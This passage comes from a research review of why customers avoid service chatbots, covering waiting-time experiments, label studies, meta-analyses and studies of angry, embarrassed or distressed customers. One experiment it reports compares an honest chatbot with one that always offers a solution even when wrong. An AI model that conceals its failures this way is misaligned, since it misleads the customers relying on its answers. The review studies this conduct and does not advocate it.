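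The evidence for this is weak. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046) in a test for an effect in one direction. The estimated effects for short and long waits also differ by only about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference, so the true effects could easily be the same. There is stronger evidence that longer waits reduced use of the split route in general. Doubling the times lowered it by an average of 4.4 percentage points across all the versions, including those that never mentioned a chatbot.

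In a later experiment, two research assistants acted as the live agent in a chat window. They didn't know what the researchers expected to find, and they followed a script to greet participants and ask for their "issue type". Chatbot use was 7 percentage points lower than in the version that only labelled the agent as human. Because these conversations were so brief and mechanical, a helpful employee might have a larger effect, and studies that only describe one option as human probably underestimate how much people want a person.

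Another variant, in which nobody played the live agent, points to a different explanation. Participants held down a button during the live agent's service instead of responding to prompts, and use of the chatbot fell by about 10 points, more than with real humans. Kagan and colleagues had expected holding a button to feel more human, but when they asked a separate group without mentioning chatbots or live agents, 31% said holding felt more like a live agent and 27% said the same of the prompts. Participants may have found holding the button easier. In both variants, the comparison group came from the first experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the new or old version.

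Participants who had used chatbots outside the experiment chose the chatbot 13–26% more often than those who had not. Experience may have made them more comfortable with chatbots, or people who were already comfortable with chatbots may have been more likely to use them.

### Averages, honesty and priority

If customers avoid chatbots because of what happens after a chatbot fails, companies could change what happens then without building a better chatbot. Kagan and colleagues tested two ways of presenting the choice and simulated a change to the queue.

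The researchers first showed participants the average total time for each route. This made no difference when times were short, but raised the chatbot's use by up to 20 percentage points when they were long. Some of what looks like risk aversion may be difficulty with the arithmetic, because few people can work out 40 + 0.4 × 80 in their heads while choosing. Participants still avoided the chatbot somewhat even with the averages shown. The researchers estimated that the chatbot success rate at which participants were indifferent between the two routes fell only from 64% to about 61%.

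The other test varied the chatbot's honesty. In the standard version, it admitted when it could not solve a problem. In the alternative, it always offered a solution, which was sometimes wrong. With short times, participants were more willing to use the honest chatbot, by 5 to 10 points in the choices where it was faster, but with long times honesty made no difference.

The experiment probably understates the value of honesty, because a wrong solution had almost no consequences for participants. In contrast, the bank customer who twice heard that a dispute was under way lost days. Honesty may also be harder to build into a chatbot that uses a language model than into the one in the experiment, which the researchers had programmed to detect when it had failed.

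Kagan and colleagues simulated giving priority to customers whose chatbot had failed. Their experiments had shown that people choose the chatbot more often when the wait after a failure is shorter. They used their estimates of participants' preferences to calculate how many customers would choose each route, and how much staff time a company would need to keep its promised waiting times. In the simulation, customers coming from a failed chatbot waited 10% less than those who had gone straight to a person. Priority alone cut staffing costs by up to 11.5–14.7%, depending on the chatbot's success rate. Combining it with honesty and average times saved up to 19.7% when the chatbot solved half of all problems.

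The 19.7% saving is the highest value in a simulation of a fairly busy service, and no company has achieved it. It applies to a company that starts with a chatbot that does not disclose its failures, shows no average times and gives its users no priority. The simulated savings were much smaller when queues were very short, because few customers wanted the chatbot, and when queues were very long, because most customers were already using it. The 19.7% and the remedies come from the April 2025 preprint. The abstract of the journal version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, keeps the findings on gatekeeper and algorithm aversion but replaces the remedies with an example of how much a company should invest in technology and staff.

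In the simulation, which kept the average wait the same, priority also made customers who went straight to a person wait longer. Some of them would have had good reasons to skip the chatbot, such as a complicated case or difficulty typing. If the advantage were large, customers might also start a chat they expected to fail just to move up the queue. That would waste their time, and the company couldn't infer from their use of the chatbot whether they liked it.

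A better handover might help without making anyone else wait. In a survey for their companion model, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, found that customers preferred a "warm" transfer, in which the first agent explains the case to the next, even when it took longer. Their model assumes that chatbots can't explain the case, but an AI agent could do so by writing a good summary for the employee. However, some customers are already upset when they are handed over, and Wang and colleagues found human help much less effective with them.

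### Seconds, money and health

Each choice in these experiments had very low stakes. In the short version, the average times for the two routes differed by at most 10 seconds, worth about 6 cents at the rate participants were earning. In the long version, the difference was worth at most about 12 cents. Kagan and colleagues call longer waits higher stakes, but an 80-second wait is still trivial compared with a lost benefit payment.

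Delays of seconds have a small effect on how people use real chatbots. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) studied visitors to a website for comparing chatbots. When the first answers took about 2.7 times as long as usual, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by about two percentage points. Those visitors knew they were testing models and could leave whenever they liked, which is harder for someone with a blocked bank card.

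Inferring attitudes to money from attitudes to time is also risky. Earlier research reviewed by Kagan and colleagues mostly finds that people avoid risks with their time, but some studies find them indifferent to such risks or even attracted to them. People can't save up time as they can money, and they can sometimes do something else while they wait. A customer on hold for twenty minutes can cook dinner, but participants had to keep watching the screen.

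The most important omission is differences in accuracy, since every participant eventually got the same result and only the wait varied. In real service, the chatbot might reach the wrong decision, and even a small difference in accuracy can matter far more than the wait. Suppose a customer disputes a $500 charge, and the chatbot wrongly rejects such disputes in one more case per hundred than an employee would. Using the chatbot then adds $5 to the customer's expected loss. A customer who values their time at $20 an hour should be willing to wait up to fifteen minutes longer to avoid that loss, even if they have no aversion to chatbots, transfers or risk. If the employee were less accurate, the same customer should choose the chatbot even if it were slower.

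With health, the possible loss can be so large that waiting time hardly matters. A patient asking whether two medicines are safe to take together should want the most reliable answer, provided it comes soon enough. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how much people would give up to have a human decide about their money or health. Studies that vary the task and the outcome are a better guide to that. The experiments do show that people may avoid a chatbot even when only a few seconds are at stake.

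### What happens as chatbots fail less often

Kagan and colleagues estimate that participants treated each failure as if it added about eight seconds with the chatbot, on top of the 40 seconds of queueing and service that followed. This penalty averages about five seconds per attempt at a success rate of 40%, but less than one second at 90%. The researchers therefore expect reluctance to use chatbots to drop substantially once chatbots perform about as well as people. The prediction is reasonable for customers who only want their problem solved quickly, since the pre-tests found no bias when performance was equal. It applies much less clearly to those who want sympathy, discretion or someone to hold responsible.

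Customers also have to find out that the chatbot has improved. Participants knew the exact success rate before choosing, but real customers rely on memory. Gartner found that few would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. The model treats each choice as separate, so it leaves out how a failure affects later choices.

An average success rate can also mislead individual customers. A chatbot might solve 95% of delivery questions but only 20% of billing disputes. If most customers ask about deliveries, the company could truthfully advertise a success rate near 90%, but a customer who relied on that figure for a billing dispute would probably waste time with the chatbot. Success rates for each type of problem would be more useful. They would also help to distinguish customers who dislike chatbots from those who correctly expect the chatbot to fail.

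The queue for a person will also change. As chatbots take over the easy cases, employees spend more of their time on difficult ones of unpredictable length. *Queue & AI* (2026) finds that AI can reduce the average human time per task and still make people wait longer, because a few long cases hold up everyone behind them. In the paper's model, this happens when the human team was not very busy before, and AI shortens the wait only if the team was already under considerable pressure. A company that cuts staff in line with the average time saved could therefore make the remaining customers wait longer than before.

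Dada and colleagues model a company that chooses how good a chatbot to build and how many first-line employees to keep. In their numerical examples, the most profitable choices vary greatly with costs. In one example, the company trains the chatbot to solve only about 29% of problems, because further training would cost more than it earned. Adding the chatbot still improves the human service. Employees keep working on a problem until they solve it, whereas the most profitable policy without the chatbot was to pass customers on after one failed attempt.

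When training is cheap and wages are moderate or high, the company builds a chatbot that solves 90% of problems and employs no first-line staff. Customers can reach experts only after the chatbot has failed. Rapid progress in AI makes this example more realistic than it was when the researchers interviewed a service provider in 2022. Such a company might serve the average customer well, but customers would no longer have the choice that Kagan and colleagues studied, and even those who knew from the start that the chatbot couldn't help would have to use it first.

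## Experiments on the task, the stakes and the outcome

In the experiments on waiting, every participant got the same result. Other researchers have kept the service the same and changed who people believe provides it, along with one other feature, such as the type of task, the harm a mistake could do, or whether the answer is yes or no. They have drawn bold conclusions from single experiments, for example that people distrust machines with subjective tasks or medical decisions. Two meta-analyses from 2025, each pooling hundreds of results, suggest that people care a lot about whether the machine seems able to do the job, and that some findings from single experiments are less general than they first appeared.

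### What a label experiment measures

In the usual design, participants read about a service or go through one. The researchers tell some that a person provides it and others that a machine does, and they also vary one other feature. Suppose that customers who get a refund rate the company 6.0 out of 7 if they think a person decided and 5.5 if they think an algorithm did, while customers who don't get one rate it 3.0 and 2.9. The algorithm label then lowers the rating by 0.5 points when customers get a refund but by only 0.1 when they don't, so the label's effect depends on the outcome.

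Because both groups get the same service, the difference can't come from slower replies or worse answers. Haverals and Martin (2026) used a particularly clear version of this design in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. They asked 556 people which of two passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and the other by GPT-4, better matched a literary style. Participants chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The difference between the last two figures, 13.7 percentage points, measures the bias towards whichever passage carried the human label. Some of that bias may be respect for a famous author, since the human label named Queneau. Haverals and Martin also tried neutral labels, but only on AI models.

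*MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (Digital Health Insights, 2025) describes a study in which 300 people rated medical advice without knowing who had written it. They rated the AI's answers as more trustworthy and satisfying than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong, so a high rating for a chatbot's answer is poor evidence that the answer is right.

Like the advice experiments of Logg and colleagues, label experiments hold quality constant, so a company can't learn from them how customers will react to an actual change of provider. The label also changes what people expect. Unless the researchers state how accurate each provider is, participants may prefer the person because they assume the machine makes more mistakes.

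### Subjective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarise six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. They conclude that people trust algorithms more with objective tasks, which depend on measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition. In one experiment, they ran advertisements for advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, the click rate was 2.1% for the human version and 0.5% for the algorithmic version. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%.

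Clicks are real behaviour, but dating and finance differ in many ways besides subjectivity. In 2019, for instance, people may have had more reason to think software was good with numbers than good at romance.

Another of the experiments avoided this problem by keeping the task the same. Participants read either that share prices depend on numerical indicators or that feelings and intuition drive them, and could then rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Their average reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 after the description about indicators and 0.22 after the one about feelings. Other participants also read that algorithms could create art and music and understand emotions. Their averages were 0.40 and 0.36, so the description of the task made no clear difference.

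Companies can use this finding without improving their service. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes a test in which an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice attracted more clicks when it promoted the use of "objective, quantifiable data", although the advice was the same. A bank could describe handling a disputed charge as checking records against rules, and customers might accept a chatbot more readily even if it handled disputes badly.

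These experiments also reflect what people believed before ChatGPT. A participant in 2019 may have been surprised to read that software could write poetry, but many customers in 2026 have asked a chatbot for a poem. If the stock index result still holds, a task's subjectivity should be a weaker reason to avoid machines now than it was then.

### Medicine and the average patient

In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge summarise the experiments on medical AI they published in 2019. Participants were less willing to use care from an AI than from a comparable human provider. They would also pay more to switch from the AI to the human than from the human to the AI.

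The researchers attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the fear that a machine will overlook what makes a patient different. Rowe's *Despite diagnostic advances, patients still wary of AI* quotes an article in which two of them write that people see medical AI as "suited to treat an average patient". Several results support this explanation. The reluctance disappeared when the AI tailored its care to the patient and when participants judged care for someone else. It also disappeared when a human oversaw the AI's decisions.

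Pezzo and Beckstead disputed how strong the reluctance was. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (2020), they reanalysed three of the experiments, which concerned skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants rated their preference from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning no preference and higher numbers favouring the AI. They preferred the human when the two providers were equally accurate, but on average they preferred the AI when it was more accurate. The average ratings were between 4.64 and 5.25 when the AI was slightly better, and between 5.48 and 5.97 when it was much better.

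Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI, only that participants gave an AI less credit for being better than they gave a human who was better by the same amount. Both sides are right about the data. The reanalysis can help a hospital judge whether patients will accept a more accurate AI, while the original comparison shows how much more readily they would have accepted an equally accurate doctor.

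In another experiment, participants chose between human and automated providers that differed in accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). Whether the provider was human mattered about as much as accuracy, and both mattered far more than price. The average weight on an automated provider was −29.78, meaning that participants preferred a human on average, but they varied widely (the standard deviation was 52.23). If the weights followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have favoured the machine when accuracy and price were equal.

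Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, ran five experiments with 2,699 participants and concluded that people resist medical AI partly because algorithms seem hard to understand and partly because people overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. An angry customer might make the same mistake about a bank employee, whose reasons for refusing a refund can be as hard to understand as a chatbot's.

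Human oversight may reassure people less than the experiments on medical AI suggest. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite earlier research in which people preferred doctors who did not consult an algorithm to doctors who did. Patients may prefer a supervised AI to an AI alone, but still prefer a doctor who uses no AI to either.

### Good news and bad news

Customers often contact a company because they want it to decide something in their favour. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how people react when an algorithm or a person accepts or rejects them, for example when they apply for something. Participants reacted less positively when an algorithm accepted them than when a person did. The difference was smaller when they were rejected.

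Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, explains the result in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms*. Customers feel better about being accepted when a person made the decision. But customers who are rejected protect their self-esteem by blaming whoever or whatever made the decision, so they react about the same way to an algorithm as to a person. The managers the researchers asked had expected a different result.

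Customers often need an employee more after a refusal than after good news. Someone whose claim the company has wrongly rejected may badly need an employee who can reverse the decision, while someone who has just received a refund has little further need of one. But a company that cares only about its ratings might conclude that people should deliver good news and machines should deliver refusals.

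The studies measured how customers reacted to a decision, not whether they wanted a person to review it, so the results don't show that rejected customers are indifferent to human help. A customer might be equally angry with a company whether software or an employee refused a refund, and in both cases want to speak to a manager.

### Suspicion of the company's motives

Castelo later led a study of service bots that tested customers' reactions to both the service and the company. *Service bots turn off customers* (University of Alberta, 2023) reports that the researchers randomly assigned participants to a human or a bot for transactions such as ordering in a coffee shop, booking a hotel or dealing with a phone company. Some participants used a chatbot but believed it was a person. People who thought they were dealing with a bot gave lower ratings even when the service was the same, most often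 because they believed automation served the company rather than the customer.

This suspicion is reasonable, because companies such as Klarna publicise what their chatbots save, and customers seldom see how much of the saving goes into lower prices. Kagan and colleagues may have found no clear dislike of chatbots that performed as well as a live agent partly because their participants had no company to suspect of cutting costs. Someone could be willing to use a chatbot and still think less of the company for providing one.

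In one of Castelo's experiments, the bot answered every question and was far faster than a person, and customers rated it above the human. This shows that a good enough bot can overcome the penalty. It doesn't prove that suspicion of the company's motives caused the penalty, because people prefer faster service whether or not they are suspicious. A stricter test would keep the speed the same and vary only what the company said it did with the savings.

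Castelo and his co-authors recommend that companies offer discounts if their bot is not clearly better than a person. The discounts would give customers a share of the savings, but would be little help to someone whose problem the bot can't solve.

### What holds across many experiments

One experiment's result may depend on its wording, its participants or chance, but meta-analyses can show whether the result is typical. To combine studies that use different scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. In the analyses below, a positive d means people preferred the AI, and a negative d means they preferred the human. If ratings follow bell curves, a d of −0.50 means a randomly chosen person assigned to the human gives a higher rating than one assigned to the AI about 64% of the time.

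Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, analysed 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a person and the task doesn't seem to require personal treatment. The average effect size (d) was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise, where positive values indicate a preference for AI. The next table gives a more detailed breakdown, from which Qin and colleagues removed eight extreme results.

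| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than a person | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable than a person | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The pattern fits the medical experiments. People may accept that an AI is better at reading scans and still want a doctor who will consider their circumstances. But the −0.43 figure for this situation comes from only 14 samples of participants, so it is less certain than the others. Even when both conditions held, results varied so much that a new study could easily find a slight preference for humans.

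The theory also fits some of the survey results. Most of SurveyMonkey's respondents wanted a person for a billing dispute, which seems to require personal attention. But most also wanted one for a question about prices, which does not. The theory can explain the preference on prices only if many respondents doubted that a chatbot could give them the right price, and chatbots may well have failed to do so for them before.

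Much of the resistance to AI in emotional tasks seems to come from doubts about its capability. Qin and colleagues asked 13 people to rate how much each type of decision involved emotions. When the AI seemed more capable than a person, the average effect size (d) was 0.18 for emotional decisions and 0.07 for unemotional ones. When it seemed less capable, the figures were −0.50 and −0.53. So people didn't object to AI just because a decision involved emotions, though making an emotional decision is different from dealing with an upset customer.

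The second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average preference for humans (d = −0.21). Its full results, published online, compare many kinds of task and AI.

| Comparison | Average d | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective task | −0.26 or −0.19 | No |
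| Serious or minor consequences | −0.28 or −0.17 | No |
| AI does or doesn't recognise what is unique about the person | −0.13 or −0.24 | No |
| AI has extensive or limited autonomy | −0.28 or −0.05 | Yes |
| AI performs worse than, as well as or better than the human | −0.53, −0.23 or −0.11 | Yes, between worse and the other two |
| The human is or isn't an expert | −0.27 or 0.01 | Yes |

The 2019 finding about subjective tasks hardly appears here. There is no clear support for uniqueness neglect either, although the difference is in the direction Longoni and colleagues would predict. The evidence on performance and autonomy is firmer. People were most averse to AI that performed worse than a human, and showed almost no aversion when a person kept much of the control. *From Tools to Agents*, a third meta-analysis, by Li, Lai and Wang, also identifies capability as one of the main influences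 on acceptance.

In much of the research, people choose between an AI and an expert such as a doctor. When the human was not an expert, participants on average had no preference. Customers may therefore have a weaker preference for a junior customer service employee who follows a script than the medical experiments suggest, especially if that employee can't approve a refund.

Attitudes toward AI have also become less negative over time. Zehnle and colleagues found an average d of −0.42 in research from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in research from 2020 onwards. In the later period, participants judged AI about as competent as humans, but they still felt somewhat less positive about it and were a little less willing to use it.

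The two 2025 meta-analyses provide little evidence about the AI agents of 2026, because the newest studies included by Qin and colleagues date from 2022 and those included by Zehnle and colleagues from 2023. Haverals and Martin collected their data in 2025 but used passages from GPT-4, which was no longer the most advanced model. If AI agents now seem more capable than employees for many tasks, the theory of Qin and colleagues predicts that customers will want a machine for routine requests but continue to want a person when they think their circumstances matter. Experiments with current agents could test this prediction.

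The two meta-analyses also disagree about physical robots. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to them than to algorithms without a body. Zehnle and colleagues found the opposite, with a d of −0.83 for robots, but that figure comes from only 13 of their 440 results. They also report that aversion is smaller in more realistic research, but in their separate comparisons neither field settings nor real incentives made a significant difference, and aversion was slightly greater in the field.

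Neither analysis compares acceptances with rejections or tests what people think of the company's motives, so the findings of Yalcin and colleagues and of Castelo's 2023 study rest on their own experiments.

### Three kinds of stakes

People often say that a human should handle high-stakes decisions. The stakes can be high because a mistake would be costly, because it would be hard to reverse, or because the decision is morally serious, and a decision can have one of these features without the others. If a chatbot wrongly refuses a $500 refund, the mistake is costly, but the company can correct it the next day. If a chatbot rebooks a traveller on the wrong flight, a correction may come too late to get them to a wedding on time. If software decides that a benefit claimant has lied, the accusation may be serious even if little money is involved.

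The evidence is best for the cost of a mistake, though even there it isn't strong. It is suggestive for moral weight, and there is almost no evidence for reversibility. Kagan and colleagues raised the stakes by making people wait longer, which didn't vary any of these three factors.

**The seriousness of a mistake.** Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked students at a German university to imagine running a business and to choose an algorithm or human experts to provide its service. Each student saw one of six services. Mistakes could do serious harm in three of them (driving, reading medical scans and assessing criminal case files) but not in the other three (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). The algorithm always had a 70% chance of success and the experts 60%. Students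 earned an extra €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts reduced their expected payment by €0.40.

Students chose the experts more often as the possible consequences became more serious. Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy because people gave up the better chance of success where failure would do the most harm.

The experiment used real payments and known success rates, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how serious a mistake would be. The services also differ in how familiar people are with automation, since students are far more likely to have seen a computer-generated weather forecast than to have had software assess a criminal case. The students also rated the seriousness of the situation before they chose, which may have made them think about it more. The €4 was the same for every service, so the experiment varied the harm to imaginary customers but not the students'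 own losses.

Zehnle and colleagues' comparison points in the same direction but is inconclusive. The difference in d between serious and minor consequences was 0.11, with a margin of error that includes both zero and a difference about twice as large. Consequences probably matter, but much less than headlines about individual experiments suggest. A better test for customer service would have the same chatbot handle $5 and $500 disputes, with participants' own money at stake.

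Neither meta-analysis compares reversible decisions with irreversible ones. The students in Filiz and colleagues' experiment may have thought about reversibility, since a car crash is harder to undo than a bad recipe, but the design can't separate the effect of reversibility from the effect of the amount of harm.

The closest evidence concerns control before a decision becomes final. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out, for a bonus of up to £5. People who could adjust each of a statistical model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles were more willing to use the model than those who had to accept its predictions unchanged or do without them. This replicated an earlier finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey.

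Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference, but only 180 participants could choose whether to use it, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points. The result suggests that letting customers correct an AI agent's draft before the agent submits a claim might reassure them more than a long explanation. Letting them reverse a decision afterwards could have a similar effect, but that is a guess.

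**Moral weight.** Zehnle and colleagues found an average d of −0.45 in legal and public safety settings and −0.40 in social welfare, both significantly different from the −0.12 in operations and management. Little other evidence bears on public services, but these results suggest that claimants may be more reluctant than customers to deal with AI. However, only 15 results concerned social welfare, and decisions about benefits or criminal charges also have serious practical consequences, which may account for some of the difference. In healthcare, where decisions are also grave, the average was only −0.19.

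Experiments on judges address the moral question more directly. In a 2022 dissertation, *Consumers in the Age of AI*, Yalcin reports two experiments in which people trusted algorithmic judges less than human ones and were less willing to go to court if an algorithm would decide. The loss of trust was greatest in emotionally complex cases. Participants saw algorithms as faster and cheaper, which might matter to someone with a small claim. These results don't show whether people distrusted algorithms because of the decision's moral weight or because they believed software would misunderstand the case.

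Reviewing earlier research, Protte and Mir Djawadi report that people often reject algorithmic advice in medicine, criminal justice and military decisions even when it agrees with what humans would decide. This is better evidence of a moral objection, because a fear of mistakes can't easily explain why people reject the same answer from a machine.

Their own experiment shows that the clarity of a machine's checking rules can matter too. Participants privately saw a random number and reported it. Higher reports earned more money, but participants were penalized if the check caught them lying. When the checking rules were clear, people cheated by similar amounts whether a human or a machine checked them. When the rules were obscure, they cheated more if the machine checked them, and tended either to be completely honest or to claim the maximum. Claimants might therefore exaggerate more if a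 benefits office automated its checks without explaining them, although a game with small payments is weak evidence of how claimants would behave.

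## Experiments on anger, distress and embarrassment

A customer's mood can affect whether they want to deal with a human or an AI, and the effect depends on the mood. In experiments, angry customers responded more negatively to a chatbot when it had a human name and face, while embarrassed shoppers preferred a chatbot to a person as long as it was clearly a machine. People looking for sympathy often rated AI replies above human ones, but they chose a human to reply to them more often than an AI.

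### Angry customers and a chatbot called Jamie

Companies often give chatbots a name and a face to make them seem friendlier. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) tested how angry customers respond to such chatbots. In one experiment, 201 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken and that the replacement would come too late. Some read a version designed to make them angry, in which the company had also kept them on hold and passed them between employees.

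Participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a face and wrote in the first person. Both chatbots asked the same questions, mostly through menus, and ended by promising participants that an employee would contact them. A separate experiment repeated the test with a story meant to make people sad. The table shows average satisfaction in stars out of five.

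| Mood | Plain chatbot | Humanlike chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Sad (separate experiment) | 1.90 | 2.53 |

The humanlike chatbot did worse with angry participants and better with sad ones. The difference in the neutral group was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Software that sorts customers only into positive and negative moods would treat angry and sad people alike and give one of those groups the wrong chatbot.

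Crolic and colleagues blame raised expectations. In another experiment, before the chat, participants expected Jamie to do more for them than the plain chatbot (averages of 5.50 and 4.94 out of 7), but afterwards they rated the two about equally (3.88 and 4.09). Jamie disappointed people more, whatever their mood, but only angry participants were less willing to buy from the company after chatting with Jamie than with the plain chatbot (2.73 and 3.57). The explanation is plausible, though a formal test of whether disappointment affected angry people more than others was inconclusive.

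When the chatbot left their questions unanswered, angry participants gave the company an average rating of 4.28 out of 7 with the humanlike chatbot and 5.06 with the plain one. When it answered their questions, they rated the company equally well with either version.

A warning not to expect too much also closed the gap, but it was a poor substitute for solving the problem. For the humanlike chatbot, the company's rating was 4.32 with the warning and 3.90 without it. For the plain one, it was 4.25 with the warning and 4.63 without it. Angry participants therefore rated the company highest when the chatbot was plain and there was no warning.

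Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 real chats from 2016 and 2017 with a mobile phone company's chatbot, which had a name, a cartoon face and a list of likes and dislikes. Customers who used angry words gave lower ratings if they also addressed the chatbot by name. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because customers rated only 7.5% of the chats and the result was barely statistically significant. Some customers may also have used the name because they were already losing patience.

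None of these experiments included a human agent, so they don't show that angry customers would have been happier with a person. They do show that a company shouldn't give those customers a chatbot that looks more capable than it is. Crolic and colleagues mention sending angry customers straight to an employee, but point out that this costs more and that employees also work under constraints.

University of Kansas' *Study finds people prefer AI chatbots when discussing embarrassing health info* (2025) describes the closest test of that choice, a small experiment in which 100 people watched either film clips chosen to anger or embarrass them or neutral nature videos. They then discussed COVID-19 vaccines with either a chatbot or a researcher. Angry participants said they preferred a human for such information, while embarrassed participants preferred a chatbot. If the researchers split people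 evenly, each combination of mood and adviser had only about 17 people. The anger also came from a film, so there was no problem for the adviser to fix.

A company can also change how its software responds to anger. Septianto reports that customers felt more relief after a service failure when they typed to a chatbot than when they spoke to a voice bot, perhaps because typing gave them time to cool down. In separate research, customers were more satisfied when a robot said it understood they were "feeling angry" than when it said "feeling bad".

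### Embarrassed customers

For many people, the advantage of a chatbot is that it can't think less of them. The marketing researchers Jin, Walker and Reczek tested this in experiments published in 2024. *When consumers would prefer a chatbot over a person* (Grabmeier, 2024) describes one in which 386 students imagined buying medicine from one of two online pharmacies, one with human agents and the other with chatbots. The pharmacy with human agents was chosen by 91% for hay fever medicine, but 81% chose the one with chatbots for diarrhoea medicine.

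*Conversations with Machines*, a poster by Jin (2021), reports a smaller effect in an earlier experiment with about 400 students. 26% chose the chatbot for hay fever medicine and 57% for diarrhoea medicine. The direction is the same, but the difference between 57% and 81% is a reason not to treat either figure as the share of real shoppers who would avoid a human.

Other participants chatted with working software, and the researchers changed only whether it had the name "Chatbot" or a human name and picture. In one experiment, 304 students were asked ten questions for a supposed dating service, including one about how well they had met past partners' sexual needs. They could skip any question. On average, they answered 9.29 when they thought they were talking to a chatbot and 8.42 when they thought it was a person. In another, 595 people were asked nine questions about their skin, and they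 answered an average of 7.90 for the chatbot and 7.15 for the supposed person.

Participants in the skincare experiment could also leave an email address to get a free sample. Grabmeier reports that 62% did so with the chatbot and 38% with the supposed human. These figures are probably shares of the people who gave an address, because they add up to 100% and the test statistic on Jin's poster is much too small for a gap that wide between the groups. If the two groups were the same size, the statistic implies that roughly 18% gave an address to the chatbot and 11% to the supposed human, a much smaller but still useful difference.

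People were less willing to engage with a chatbot when it was made more human. When 1,316 people imagined looking for diarrhoea medicine, their average willingness to engage was 3.67 with a plain chatbot, 3.26 with one that had a cartoon face and used emotional language, and 2.95 with a human. Roddel (2025) reports in *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying ‘embarrassing’ products online* that embarrassed shoppers who couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a chatbot or a person were more likely to assume it was a person. Companies that sell such products therefore benefit from disclosing that a chatbot is a chatbot, provided its appearance doesn't undermine the disclosure.

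This may also explain findings that seem to conflict with those of Jin and colleagues. Worcester State University's *When AI Chatbots Are a Little too Personal* quotes a researcher, Chatterjee, who found that embarrassed people avoided a chatbot because it felt like a social presence that might judge them. Both sets of results suggest that people want to avoid being judged, and that a chatbot helps with this only if it doesn't feel like a person.

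A company can't tell from the product alone which customers will be embarrassed. In a pretest for *Robots do not judge*, 101 people in the UK imagined having their body fat measured. They expected to feel more embarrassed talking to someone about obesity (4.54 out of 7) than about fitness (3.47), although the measurement was the same. Offering everyone a private option is safer than guessing who needs one.

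Most of these customers wanted something simple, such as a packet of pills or a free sample. Someone whose diarrhoea has lasted two weeks may be just as embarrassed but needs a pharmacist or a doctor. Using a chatbot also spares customers from telling a human agent about the problem, but the company may keep the chat and let employees read it later. The experiments don't show how people would feel about a chatbot if they knew that.

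### Sympathy from AI

Customers in distress may want sympathy as well as a solution. AI does well when readers don't know who wrote a reply. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked 641 people to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. People had written half of the texts and GPT-4 the other half. Participants who had no information about who wrote the texts gave the AI's an average quality rating of 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for the human ones.

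Other participants read the same texts with labels saying whether a person or an AI had written them, and some of the labels were false. The AI's texts averaged 4.13 when participants believed a person had written them and 3.91 when they believed an AI had. The label mattered about half as much as the actual author, and its effect wasn't statistically significant by the researchers' strict standard. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that raters preferred AI's replies even to those of trained crisis responders, including when they knew which replies were the AI's.

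Whether a reply is labelled as human or AI seems to matter more to people who need the sympathy themselves. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies to their own emotional situations. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some to a human. Participants found the replies attributed to a human more empathetic and supportive. This advantage came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and it shrank when participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

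That suspicion is a problem for companies whose employees send replies drafted by AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people read medical advice that the researchers attributed to a human, an AI or a human working with an AI. Participants rated the supposedly human advice slightly more empathetic than the AI's (d = 0.27). Advice from a human with AI was rated no better than advice from an AI alone. Customers may therefore give an employee little credit for a message of condolence if the employee admits to using AI for it.

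### Rating AI higher and still choosing a person

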